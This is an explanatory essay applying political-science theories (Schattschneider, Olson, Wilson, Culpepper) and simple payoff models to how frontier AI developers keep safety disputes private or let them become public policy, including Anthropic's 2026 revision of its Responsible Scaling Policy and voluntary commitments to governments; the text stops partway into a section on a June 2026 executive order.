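# How frontier AI developers shape whether AI safety disputes become public policy issues

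## What it means for an AI safety dispute to be private or public

AI safety disputes are disagreements about how to test powerful AI systems, when a company may release them, and who is responsible for any damage they cause. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are central to these disputes and argue with governments, outside critics and one another. Some disputes end in private meetings, while others reach legislatures, courts and voters. Political scientists have long suspected that where a dispute ends has a large effect on who wins it.

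Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The company takes the results to a government agency, engineers on both sides agree on some extra filters, and the model goes on sale three weeks later. Perhaps thirty people ever know the question came up. Now suppose the same question reaches a state legislature, as a bill that would require such tests and fine any company that skips them. Committees hold hearings, where rival developers, investors and worried parents testify, and a governor has to sign or veto the bill with the next election in mind. The technical question is the same in both cases, but many more people and institutions have a part in answering it in the second. Political scientists call the set of participants the scope of the conflict.

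The main participants in the American disputes are these:

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, hold the models, most of the test results and much of the expertise.
- Investors, from venture capital firms to the large technology companies that finance developers, stand to lose money if a rule delays or limits a product.
- Safety groups are non-profit organisations that press for stronger protection against AI risks.
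- Employees of the developers may learn of a problem before anyone outside does, and may risk their jobs by talking about it.
- State officials (governors, legislators, attorneys general) write and enforce law for their own state.
- Federal officials sit in Congress, the White House and the agencies. Congress can also displace state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption.

### Schattschneider's argument

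The idea that scope decides outcomes comes from E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist at Wesleyan University. He sketched it in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), and developed it in a book, *The Semisovereign People* (1960).

Schattschneider argued that a conflict between two people becomes a different conflict when a third steps in, whatever the third person does. His book gives the example of a fight with a crowd around it, where "as likely as not, the audience determines the outcome of the fight". (The quotation comes from Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, part of an archive of graduate students' notes whose host does not vouch for them, though the argument matches his 1957 address.) Newcomers are very unlikely to split evenly, so whether the number of people involved doubles or grows a thousandfold,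 one side will almost always gain more than the other. Schattschneider therefore called it "fatuous" to forecast the result by comparing only the two original contestants.

If that is right, both sides have a reason to care about who takes part, and much of political strategy consists of including some people and excluding others. The side that would win with the present participants gains nothing from new ones. It can settle the outcome of the conflict in advance, as Schattschneider put it, "by confining it so narrowly that the balance of forces is known". The best way to do this is to keep the matter out of the public domain altogether, so that no public authority can help resolve it. The losing side has a reason to bring in more people. Once its position becomes intolerable, it appeals to public authority for relief, which brings in officials and everyone they answer to.

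Schattschneider called keeping a conflict small "privatization" and enlarging it "socialization". People who want to keep a conflict small talk about free enterprise, privacy, economy and local control, while people who want to enlarge one talk about equality, justice and free speech. Moving a controversy from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million also multiplies the number of potential participants by 3,500. This is why people who argue about whether a town, a state or Washington should decide an issue are often arguing about which side should win.

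Schattschneider also argued that a loser can only appeal to a public authority that has the power to act. He thought this explained why people who want to keep conflicts private so often attack government as such, since a government with less capacity to intervene leaves the loser with nobody to turn to. If no agency has the legal power to stop a model's release, a scientist who fails to persuade the developer can still complain to an agency, but it cannot block the release, and the dispute is over. Government power also matters to people inside a company. Few will start a fight if they are certain of severe punishment, and a passage by Schattschneider, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, includes protecting the contestants against retaliation among the things a resourceful government can do.

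Schattschneider also thought that delay enlarges conflicts, because every postponement gives someone another occasion to agitate. On this view, two legislative chambers, a veto and a long procedure, which many reformers treat as obstacles to change, also draw more people into a dispute. A bill that takes a year to pass brings a year of hearings and newspaper stories. A private agreement between a company and an agency need not give anyone such an occasion.

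Enlarging a conflict is risky because the weaker side can lose control of it. Schattschneider (1960, ch. 4) argued that conflicts compete for attention, and that the worst danger to any faction is that a larger and perhaps irrelevant conflict will push its own aside. This is why he called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". A safety group that goes to the public to warn about catastrophic accidents may find a year later that the argument is about jobs, children's use of chatbots, or competition with China. Each of those issues brings different allies and opponents, and some of the new allies may not care about catastrophic accidents at all.

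Schattschneider also made a narrower claim about business, which matters most for the behaviour of AI companies. He wrote that "it is the losers in intrabusiness conflict who seek redress from public authority" (quoted on Quotewise), and added that the dominant firms resist such appeals. On this view, government acts as the patron of whichever private interest has lost. This implies that "industry" has no single attitude to regulation, and that a company's view of government should depend on how it is doing against its rivals.

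According to the handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider*, he intended the book as a manifesto in defence of political parties, against theories that explained politics as bargaining among interest groups. He thought the interest-group system favoured the upper class and that large public conflicts gave ordinary people a better chance. A reader can accept his account of how scope works without agreeing that wider conflicts are usually fairer.

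### Issues that never come up

A conflict can also stay private because nobody starts it. Schattschneider wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed this idea into a theory of power in "Two Faces of Power" (1962).

Bachrach and Baratz were responding to Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven. Dahl examined who had successfully initiated proposals in three areas (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations). The people differed from area to area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method counts only disputes that took place. They argued that a group also has power if it can confine decisions to matters that do not threaten it, by influencing a community's values or rules of procedure. They later called this "nondecision-making".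 Stone (2006), in *Peter Bachrach and Morton S. Baratz. 1962. "Two Faces of Power"*, describes their position as a third way between the scholars who saw a ruling elite and the pluralists who saw dispersed power.

A decision that nobody made is hard to observe. Scholars were still arguing about such "nondecisions" in 1975, when Bachrach and Baratz answered a critic, Geoffrey Debnam, in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*. An empty record is equally consistent with a powerful company suppressing the issue and with few people caring about it. The only way to tell which happened is to look for traces, such as a draft bill that its sponsor withdrew after a phone call, an agency that asked for authority and did not get it, or an employee who says she kept quiet because of a contract.

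AI safety is prone to nondecisions because the developer usually runs the first tests and learns of dangers before anyone else. Outsiders cannot start a dispute about a danger they don't know about, so a company can avoid one by keeping a worrying result to itself.

### Quiet politics and noisy politics

Schattschneider focused on who takes part in a dispute, while Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, focused on who is paying attention. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examined corporate control in Europe and Japan, including the rules on company takeovers, which matter greatly to managers and hardly at all to voters. Political scientists call the degree of public attention to an issue its salience. Culpepper argued that organised business has the advantage when salience is low. Politicians defer to its expertise and hand questions to committees where managers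 or their appointees sit, and nobody outside objects. Because public attention is limited, most economic policy is normally made under these conditions. Groups with fewer resources can win on the few issues where they attract public concern, which they do through press coverage.

Read alongside Schattschneider, this shows that how public an AI dispute is depends on both which institution has the power to decide it and how many people are watching, and these need not go together. When a legislative committee rewrites one definition in a technical bill late in the session, the dispute is formally a matter of public policy, but hardly anyone may be watching, and in practice it may be as closed as a meeting with an agency. Conversely, a chief executive can stand beside a president on live television and promise to test every model before release, but if no authority can enforce the promise as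 law, the company still controls whether it keeps it.

Ten years after the book, when populist parties were rising and economic policy was loudly disputed, Culpepper (2021) used a commentary on a set of new studies, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, to ask how much of the theory still held. He concluded that quiet politics "seems alive and well". Through a decade of financial crisis and changes of government, Ireland had kept its bargains with American technology firms, and Hungary had kept its bargains with German carmakers. Populists in office were no more averse to backroom deals than other politicians.

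The conditions that used to make such deals respectable had weakened. Voters had less patience with experts and elites. Business had also lost much of its unity, which is probably the finding that matters most for AI. When the British government made clear after the financial crisis that it would impose structural reforms on large banks, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own. Such division gives a government the chance to play companies off against one another. Culpepper observed more generally that single companies, led by the technology giants, were replacing trade associations as the main political actors. The handful of frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they look much more like those banks than like a united industry.

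The studies he reviewed also complicate the idea that publicity favours the weak. Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on an inheritance tax, after business associations persuaded the press and then the voters that the tax would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. So organised business can win in public if it is united and has a story people believe. Powerful Danish trade unions also use quiet influence, through the same elite networks as employers, which suggests that keeping a dispute private benefits whichever groups already belong to those networks.

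Another concern in the 2021 article is that the corrective force of publicity depends on citizens seeing roughly the same news. When partisan outlets cover entirely different stories, a dispute can attract a lot of attention and still put little pressure on officials, because no common public is following it.

### What counts as a strong company

All of these theories depend on the difference between strong and weak parties, and the debate about AI companies tends to use "strong" in three senses. The first is market position, meaning the best models, the most customers and the largest revenue. The second is money, meaning what a company or its backers can spend on lobbyists, advertising and elections. The third is access to people in office, meaning whether officials take the company's calls and believe what it tells them.

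These often go together, but not always. An investor may have billions to spend and no model of its own. A market leader may have fallen out with the administration while a smaller competitor has friends in it. Culpepper makes a related distinction between structural power, which a firm has because the economy depends on it, and instrumental power, which it exercises through activities such as lobbying. Market position is a source of structural power, because a government that believes its country's growth depends on a few AI developers will hesitate to burden them even if they never lobby.

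In Hungary, this protection depended on a firm's place in the government's plans, not on size alone. BMW and Bayerische Landesbank are both big German companies, but Viktor Orbán's government made deals with the carmakers and imposed punishing taxes on the foreign banks, because it regarded manufacturing as good foreign investment and finance as bad.

Testing Schattschneider's theory that the strong prefer privacy requires assessing each party's strength on one of the three measures before the dispute begins, then observing what each party does. If "strong" meant "the side that got its way in private", the strong would always turn out to prefer privacy, and no evidence could contradict the theory. Strength is easy to assess in a dispute between a leading developer and a safety group, because the developer will usually be ahead on all three measures, but it is harder to assess in disputes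 among developers.

### Three predictions

Schattschneider opened his 1957 address by remarking that a point of view "is not something that can be proved", and he offered his own as a way of seeing. Turning it into claims that could be wrong departs somewhat from his intent, but without such claims any outcome would seem to confirm his view.

Dominant developers keep safety disputes private. They should prefer a conversation with an agency to a hearing, and a voluntary commitment (a promise that no authority can enforce as law) to a statute. It would be evidence against this claim if a leading developer chose to take a dispute to voters or legislators when a private settlement on good terms was available. A company that buys advertisements after its opponents have brought a bill is not such a case, because its opponents had already widened the dispute. Whether mass campaigning by rich firms,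 for instance through super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections, counts against the claim therefore depends largely on who moved first. Schattschneider knew that people sometimes make an issue more visible in order to stop something, since he noticed that interests opposed to public housing had sought local referenda on housing projects.

Schattschneider expected the weaker party in a dispute to try to involve more people. A safety group or an employee who fails to persuade a company should therefore go next to the press, a legislature or a court. Evidence against this prediction would be cases where such people have lost in private, have a safe and open route to the public, and still choose to keep bargaining privately. Silence alone is much weaker evidence, because the silent party may have feared retaliation or had nowhere to take the dispute, as Bachrach and Baratz suggested. It may also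 have run into the problem the economist Mancur Olson described, that people rarely organise for a benefit they would enjoy anyway. A group that goes public and loses still fits the prediction, which is about what weaker parties try to do and not whether they succeed.

The prediction for developers is that the weaker ones seek binding rules, meaning legal duties that an authority can enforce by penalty or order. This stretches his claim about business, because his losing firms wanted relief from a stronger rival, while a developer that asks for a safety law is usually asking to be bound by it too. A market leader that works for an enforceable duty while its smaller competitors oppose it would count against the prediction. The useful evidence is what a company asked for in the text of a bill, and when. General praise for regulation is not evidence either way, nor is endorsing a bill that already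 has the votes. A mixed result is quite possible. If a developer with a leading product but few friends in the White House asks Congress for binding rules, the prediction is wrong about market position but right about political access.

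## AI safety as a public good, and who has reason to organise for it

Drawing more people into a dispute takes money and time, and occasionally ends someone's career. Schattschneider expected the losing side to take this on, and a company trying to beat a rival often will. But the losing side in an AI safety dispute may be the general public. Each member of the public would gain only a little from a safer model, and would gain it whether or not they helped bring it about. Economists have explained in detail why people in that position tend to do nothing. The same reasoning explains why a developer might refuse to adopt a safeguard on its own but still want a law that imposes it on every developer.

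### Which safety benefits are public

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A lower risk of an engineered pandemic is a public good. A developer whose model refuses to help design viruses protects its own subscribers, its rivals' subscribers and people who don't use AI at all, and it can't charge most of them for that protection.

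Much of what companies call safety is different:

| Measure | Who gains | Kind of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented citations in a legal research tool | The law firm that pays for the tool | Private |
| Protection of a developer's own model against theft | The developer, and anyone a thief might harm with the model | Mixed |
| A filter that blocks help with biological weapons | Everyone, customer or not | Public |
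| A published method of testing for dangerous abilities | Other developers, and through them everyone | Public once published |

Customers pay for reliability, so competition pushes developers to supply it. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because it won't help strangers make pathogens, and a filter that sometimes blocks a legitimate biology question may drive customers away. The part of AI safety that is a public good is therefore the reduction of risk to third parties, people who would suffer from an accident or an attack though they neither bought nor sold the product.

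In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argued that the protection that comes from safe AI is a global public good, like a stable climate or a low risk of world war. Nobody can be excluded from such a good, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify because a fish that one boat catches is gone, and satellite networks don't qualify because the operator can cut people off. They argued that the computing power, research money and specialists that produce this protection don't qualify either. A researcher who works for one company, for example, is unavailable to the next.

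They drew the usual economic conclusion that markets may supply too little safety, because a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure and captures only part of the benefit. Each company can also hope to free ride, benefiting from the others' efforts without paying. Governments face a similar temptation, because a government that spends heavily on safety may fear that a rival will spend as much on military AI instead.

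How a public good comes about also affects what one company can do. Blomquist and colleagues distinguished three cases:

- Some goods need contributions from many parties that add up, as with the phasing out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.
- Some depend on the weakest link. An epidemic can start in the one country with poor disease surveillance and then cross every border.
- Some need only a single best shot, such as one laboratory's discovery of a reliable way to verify how a model will behave.

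A developer acting alone can supply a best-shot good but can do very little about a weakest-link risk, because a careless competitor's model is still on sale.

The same researchers saw dangers in calling AI safety a public good. If safety is treated as everyone's responsibility, the few companies that build the most capable systems may feel less responsible for it. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company can present ordinary product development as a service to humanity.

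### Why a million people can lose to five companies

Olson set out the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safeguard is worth 10 dollars to each of a million people, and a campaign to make it law would cost 1 million dollars. If everyone gave one dollar, everyone would come out nine dollars ahead.

But nobody has a selfish reason to give the dollar. Someone who paid for the whole campaign would spend a million dollars to get ten back. If each dollar raises the chance of success by one in a million, someone who gives one dollar gains only a thousandth of a cent in expected benefit. So she keeps her dollar and hopes that others will pay. The others reason the same way, and the campaign never starts.

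Now suppose five developers oppose the law, and the safeguard would cost each of them 1.5 million dollars. Together they would lose 7.5 million, which is less than the public would gain, so the law is worth having. Yet if a million dollars is enough to defeat the bill, any one of the five would profit by paying the whole sum. Olson called such a group "privileged", because at least one member gains enough to provide the common benefit alone. Blomquist and colleagues applied the term to great powers, which might enforce AI safety standards for their own reasons and protect other countries in the process. They added that uncoordinated action by such powers could also contribute to a race.

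Small groups can also see more easily who isn't contributing. If one of five companies stops, the others notice and can complain, whereas nobody notices one absent citizen in a million. Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance or a professional journal, or when they can compel payment, as some trade unions do. A group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk has few such benefits to offer. The wider public, Schattschneider's audience, might well decide the fight if it joined in, but Olson's reasoning implies that most people won't.

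### Where frontier safety rules fit in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this logic into a classification of policies, which he used in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). It sorts policies by whether their costs fall on a few or on many, and whether their benefits go to a few or to many. The table uses his names for the categories, and the AI examples show where typical proposals would fit.

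| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: a copyright dispute between developers and publishers | Entrepreneurial politics: compulsory safety tests for frontier models |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: a law that shields developers from lawsuits over damage | Majoritarian politics: safety research paid for by taxpayers |

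A bill that makes frontier developers test their models would impose costs on perhaps half a dozen companies and spread its benefits over everyone else. The companies will follow the bill closely, while most of the people it benefits will never hear of it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that regulators should approve frontier models before release as they approve aircraft and drugs, described a related imbalance in which large-scale risks fall on whole populations, while the developers take most of the rewards if things go well.

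Wilson called this cell entrepreneurial because somebody has to act for people who aren't organised, and that person often needs a scandal. *Certified Safe* recounts a case from American drug regulation that shows how large the scandal may have to be. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, sold mainly for strep throat in children. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. Congress had favoured drug-safety legislation for some time but passed it only in 1938, after the deaths.

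Political actors can dispute whether a bill's costs and benefits fall on a few or on many. Opponents of a safety bill have a reason to argue that start-ups and ordinary users will end up paying, because the bill then looks like a cost to many voters rather than to a few companies. Swiss business associations won their inheritance-tax vote with much the same argument. A rule can also give a developer a concentrated benefit if it burdens competitors more than that developer, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

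### When a developer would refuse to act alone but support a rule

So far the developers have appeared only as the people who pay. They also have something to gain from lower risk, because a disaster could ruin them too, through lawsuits or through a public backlash that closes down the whole industry. A simple model with four quantities shows what follows from this:

- *c* is what the safeguard costs the firm.
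- *d* is the business it loses if it adopts the safeguard and its rivals don't.
- *s* is the benefit to the firm from its own restraint.
- *S* is the benefit to the firm when every developer shows the same restraint.

Take eight developers of equal size. The safeguard costs each of them 20 million dollars, and a firm that adopts it alone loses another 50 million as customers move to faster rivals. A disaster would cost each firm 4 billion. If all eight adopt the safeguard, the chance of a disaster falls by one percentage point, which is worth 40 million to each firm. If only one adopts it, the chance falls by an eighth of a point, which is worth 5 million to that firm. These figures are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow:

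- Acting alone: *s* − *c* − *d* = 5 − 20 − 50 = −65 million dollars.
- A rule for everyone: *S* − *c* = 40 − 20 = +20 million dollars.

The second line leaves out lost business because a legal requirement would bind every rival too. A firm with these figures would decline to adopt the safeguard voluntarily but could sincerely ask the legislature to require it. A firm that cared only about its own profits and understood the risk perfectly would do both, though critics often treat the combination as proof of bad faith.

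The firm would do better still if its seven rivals complied and it did not. It would get 35 million dollars' worth of risk reduction from their compliance without paying to comply itself, and it might win 50 million in business from them, for a total of 85 million. That is 65 million more than it gets when everyone complies, so each firm has a strong incentive to break a voluntary agreement even if all eight wanted it. The expected penalty would have to exceed 65 million dollars to remove that incentive, so if the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 130 million.

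More generally, a firm acts alone when *s* is larger than *c* + *d*, and supports a rule when *S* is larger than *c*. Cheap safeguards that customers barely notice may therefore need no law. For weakest-link risks, *s* is close to zero however careful the firm is, so it has little reason to act alone. Company support is a poor guide to how good a safety rule is, because *S* counts only what the firm itself gains. A safeguard could be worth billions to society and still cost every developer more than it returns, leaving no developer with a selfish reason to support the rule.

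### Anthropic's revision of its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy for reasons that closely resemble this calculation. The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary commitment that links safeguards to the abilities of the company's models. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safety work falls behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

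In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gave up that general pledge, citing a "collective action problem". The company argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone.

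An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors, and each corresponds to a change in the model's figures.

Anthropic has promised to delay developing and releasing a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. No rival could then take its customers with an equally dangerous product, so *d* falls to zero. Its restraint also removes all of the risk instead of an eighth, so *s* rises from 5 million dollars to 40 million. Acting alone now gains Anthropic 20 million dollars instead of costing it 65 million. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the original figures then apply again.

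Anthropic voluntarily promises not to free ride: if every competitor with such an AI system can make a strong safety case, it will match their level of protection and will delay until it does. In the payoff model, a selfish firm would cheat in this situation, because free riding pays 85 million and compliance pays 20 million.

If a competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, so that *c* is small, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

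Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons as well in its announcement. It said that tests of dangerous abilities had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. This left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. It also described an anti-regulatory political climate and doubted that one company could meet the strictest standards, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". By contrast, Anthropic said it had implemented its existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, alone and at reasonable cost. The model would also predict this for a safeguard with a low *c* and a low *d*.

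Williams and Freund gave a mixed assessment in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They accepted that the collective action problem is real, but their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They pointed out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to solve the problem that Anthropic complained about. In the model's terms, a pause can change rivals' behaviour, which the formula *s* − *c* − *d* treats as fixed.

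Williams and Freund were less alarmed than some because Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if others are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund eventually concluded that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they welcomed the regular public risk reports Anthropic had added.

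Other readers objected to the broken expectation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied to this kind of complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. One commenter on the LessWrong copy quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

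Anthropic later softened the impression without restoring the pledge. According to its version log, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, keeps the clause about a significant lead and says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

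The text of the policy can't show whether the collective action problem was the real motive, because a company that simply found its promise too burdensome could have written the same pages. The company's later actions could help distinguish the two motives, since a developer that truly expects to gain from a rule on everyone should use money and political goodwill to get one. Version 3.0 does say that the best arrangement is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers, perhaps through national regulation. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts to bring this about fell short of what its own reasoning called for, though they allowed for the difficult political climate.

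### Why a developer might still oppose the rule

The model assumes that a firm sees the danger clearly and cares about it now. Either assumption can be wrong, and small changes in belief are enough to reverse the result.

The firm may think the risk is smaller than its critics do. If it believes that universal adoption would cut the chance of disaster by a quarter of a percentage point instead of a whole one, *S* falls from 40 million dollars to 10 million, and a rule that costs 20 million is no longer worth it to the firm. *Certified Safe* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that named extinction from AI as a risk, so it is hard to attribute plain disbelief to the leading companies. But signing a statement is easy, and a person can believe in a danger without believing that a particular bill would reduce it.

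A firm may also discount the future. At a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, it values a benefit ten years away at about a quarter of its size, so the 40 million again shrinks to about 10 million. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years may discount more steeply. Limited liability also lowers the value a firm places on safety, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much damage the company does to others.

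A leader may oppose the rule because it expects to win the race. Suppose the safeguard slows all eight firms and wipes out the leader's head start, worth 30 million dollars. The leader's gain of 20 million dollars then becomes a loss of 10 million. A laggard with the same view of the danger has no head start to lose and would still support the rule. This fits Schattschneider's view that the firms losing a business conflict are the ones that turn to government. Anthropic's clause suggests the opposite, since it commits the company to the most restraint when it is ahead, but the clause covers only the company's own conduct, not what laws it would accept.

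### How groups form anyway

Safety groups exist, although Olson's logic, if it held without exception, would rule them out. The political scientist Jack Walker offered an explanation of how groups like these form in "The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America" (1983). Using a survey of national associations, he found that most citizen groups had started with money from outside patrons, such as foundations, wealthy individuals and government agencies. Their founders could therefore persuade one foundation instead of a million small donors.

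Patrons also need a motive, usually a moral one. In the earlier example, the safeguard was worth 10 million dollars to the public and the campaign cost 1 million. A donor who values a dollar to a stranger at more than ten cents to herself has reason to pay for the entire campaign if she can afford it. The same threshold applies to someone who gives a single dollar, since it buys a one-in-a-million chance of a 10-million-dollar public benefit, which is worth ten dollars on average. Moral concern may also lead an employee to report a danger when silence would be better for his career.

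AI safety is well suited to patronage because it has attracted a few very rich people who worry about catastrophe, and some safety advocates now give to election campaigns as well as research groups. But when a movement relies on a few large gifts, its donors choose which risks get attention and can stop giving at any time. Opponents can also describe the whole effort as one group of rich people against another. Such a movement may have offices and experts long before many voters support it.

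Opposition to local harms is easier to organise. Suppose a noisy data centre would cost each of 500 nearby households 4,000 dollars in lost property value. The total loss would be 2 million dollars, only a fifth of what the safeguard was worth to the public. If a lawyer to fight the project costs 20,000 dollars, ten households could pay 2,000 each and still come out ahead if they won, even if the other 490 gave nothing. The neighbours also know one another, can hear the noise, and have a planning board that can reject the project. People who want protection from a possible pandemic have none of these advantages, which helps to explain why opposition to data centres can draw crowds that warnings about catastrophic risk don't.

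Blomquist and colleagues saw some promise in starting locally. International standards for nuclear, aviation and food safety all grew out of national or local concerns, and the accident at the Three Mile Island power station led to changes in American practice first. But in those cases the local event was an example of the wider danger. Noise from a data centre is a different problem from a model that can help design a virus, and the neighbours may be satisfied if the developer builds in another county instead and trains the same model there.

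## Voluntary commitments and private agreements with governments

A developer facing a proposed safety law can try to satisfy its opponents by giving them part of what the law would give them. For example, it may promise outside tests or let a government agency examine its models before release. If this leaves the opponents with little more to gain from a law, they may stop pressing for one, and the dispute never reaches the legislature.

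### How a voluntary standard stops a campaign

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled how much an industry would have to cut pollution voluntarily to avoid a legal standard. Their model is a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much to clean up. Citizens see the result and decide whether organising is worth the cost. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a legal standard. If they don't, the voluntary standard stands.

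Citizens organise only if their gain under the legal standard, *B(r)*, exceeds their gain under the voluntary standard, *B(v)*, by more than their cost of organising, *K*. The firms can work this out, so they offer the lowest voluntary standard that keeps *B(r)* − *B(v)* no larger than *K*, as long as it costs them less than the law would.

This simplified version uses invented figures. A proposed law would require ten outside tests of every new model. Each test is worth 2 million dollars to the public and costs the developers 1.5 million. A campaign for the law costs 8 million dollars and is certain to succeed.

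If the developers do nothing, the law is worth 20 million dollars to the public, or 12 million after paying for the campaign, so the campaign goes ahead. If they volunteer for five tests, the law would add five more, worth 10 million, and the campaign is still worth running. If they volunteer for six, the law would add only four more, worth 8 million, which is what the campaign costs, so nobody has a reason to start it. The developers then spend 9 million dollars on six tests instead of 15 million on ten.

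The offer depends heavily on what it costs the other side to organise:

| Cost of the campaign | Tests the developers offer | Cost to the developers | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million dollars | 9 | 13.5 million | 18 million |
| 8 million dollars | 6 | 9 million | 12 million |
| 14 million dollars | 3 | 4.5 million | 6 million |
| 20 million dollars | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the public loses nothing by not campaigning, because it gets 12 million dollars' worth of tests for free, and winning the law would also have left it with 12 million after expenses. Maxwell and his co-authors identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves everybody at least as well off, once the costs of political campaigning are counted. In the last row, however, opponents who cannot afford to organise get no tests. For the reasons Olson gave, organising a scattered public may cost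 far more than the campaign itself.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, reasoning that citizens who already belong to such groups can organise more easily. Firms cut their releases more where membership was higher, as the theory predicts. But places with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or managers who care more about pollution, and either could produce the same pattern.

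Federal law already required chemical factories to report their toxic releases, so citizens could check whether a voluntary improvement was real. AI developers' voluntary commitments are harder to check. A developer that promises six tests and runs only two will, until someone finds out, discourage its opponents from organizing as effectively as one that runs all six.

The three-stage game leaves out the effect of time. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models companies, activists and a regulator who act repeatedly. Self-regulation saves the administrative costs of writing and enforcing a rule, but it also causes delays. When there is an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to head off public regulation, which benefits the firms and harms the activists. Egorov and Harstad thought their results fitted the greater reliance on self-regulation in the United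 States and on public regulation in Europe.

### Do voluntary programmes reduce the demand for laws?

These models assume that citizens calculate, which real citizens may not do. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used survey experiments to test whether a company's voluntary environmental programme would reduce support for a stricter law. The participants were voters, activists and government officials, three groups that might demand environmental regulation. Audubon, an American bird-conservation society, helped the researchers reach the activists.

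It did in all three groups, even though the programmes were relatively modest. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which fits the model, since a law adds much less when there are no companies outside the programme for it to cover.

The results for activists and officials probably matter more for AI than the result for voters, most of whom would not have campaigned for a testing law. Activists draft bills and look for sponsors, and officials decide whether a bill is worth their time, so a modest programme that satisfies a few hundred of them could end a campaign that millions would have mildly supported. However, the experiments concerned the environment, and participants were told about the programme. Voters who have never heard of an AI company's promise can't be reassured by it. Announcing a promise may also increase support for a law by alerting people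 to a problem they had not thought needed one.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

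At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No authority could enforce these promises. Anthropic drew criticism when it weakened its own pause commitment in February 2026, but it did not have to answer to a regulator.

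### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump repealed many of Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). About seventeen months later, he signed his own order, which let the government examine new models before release.

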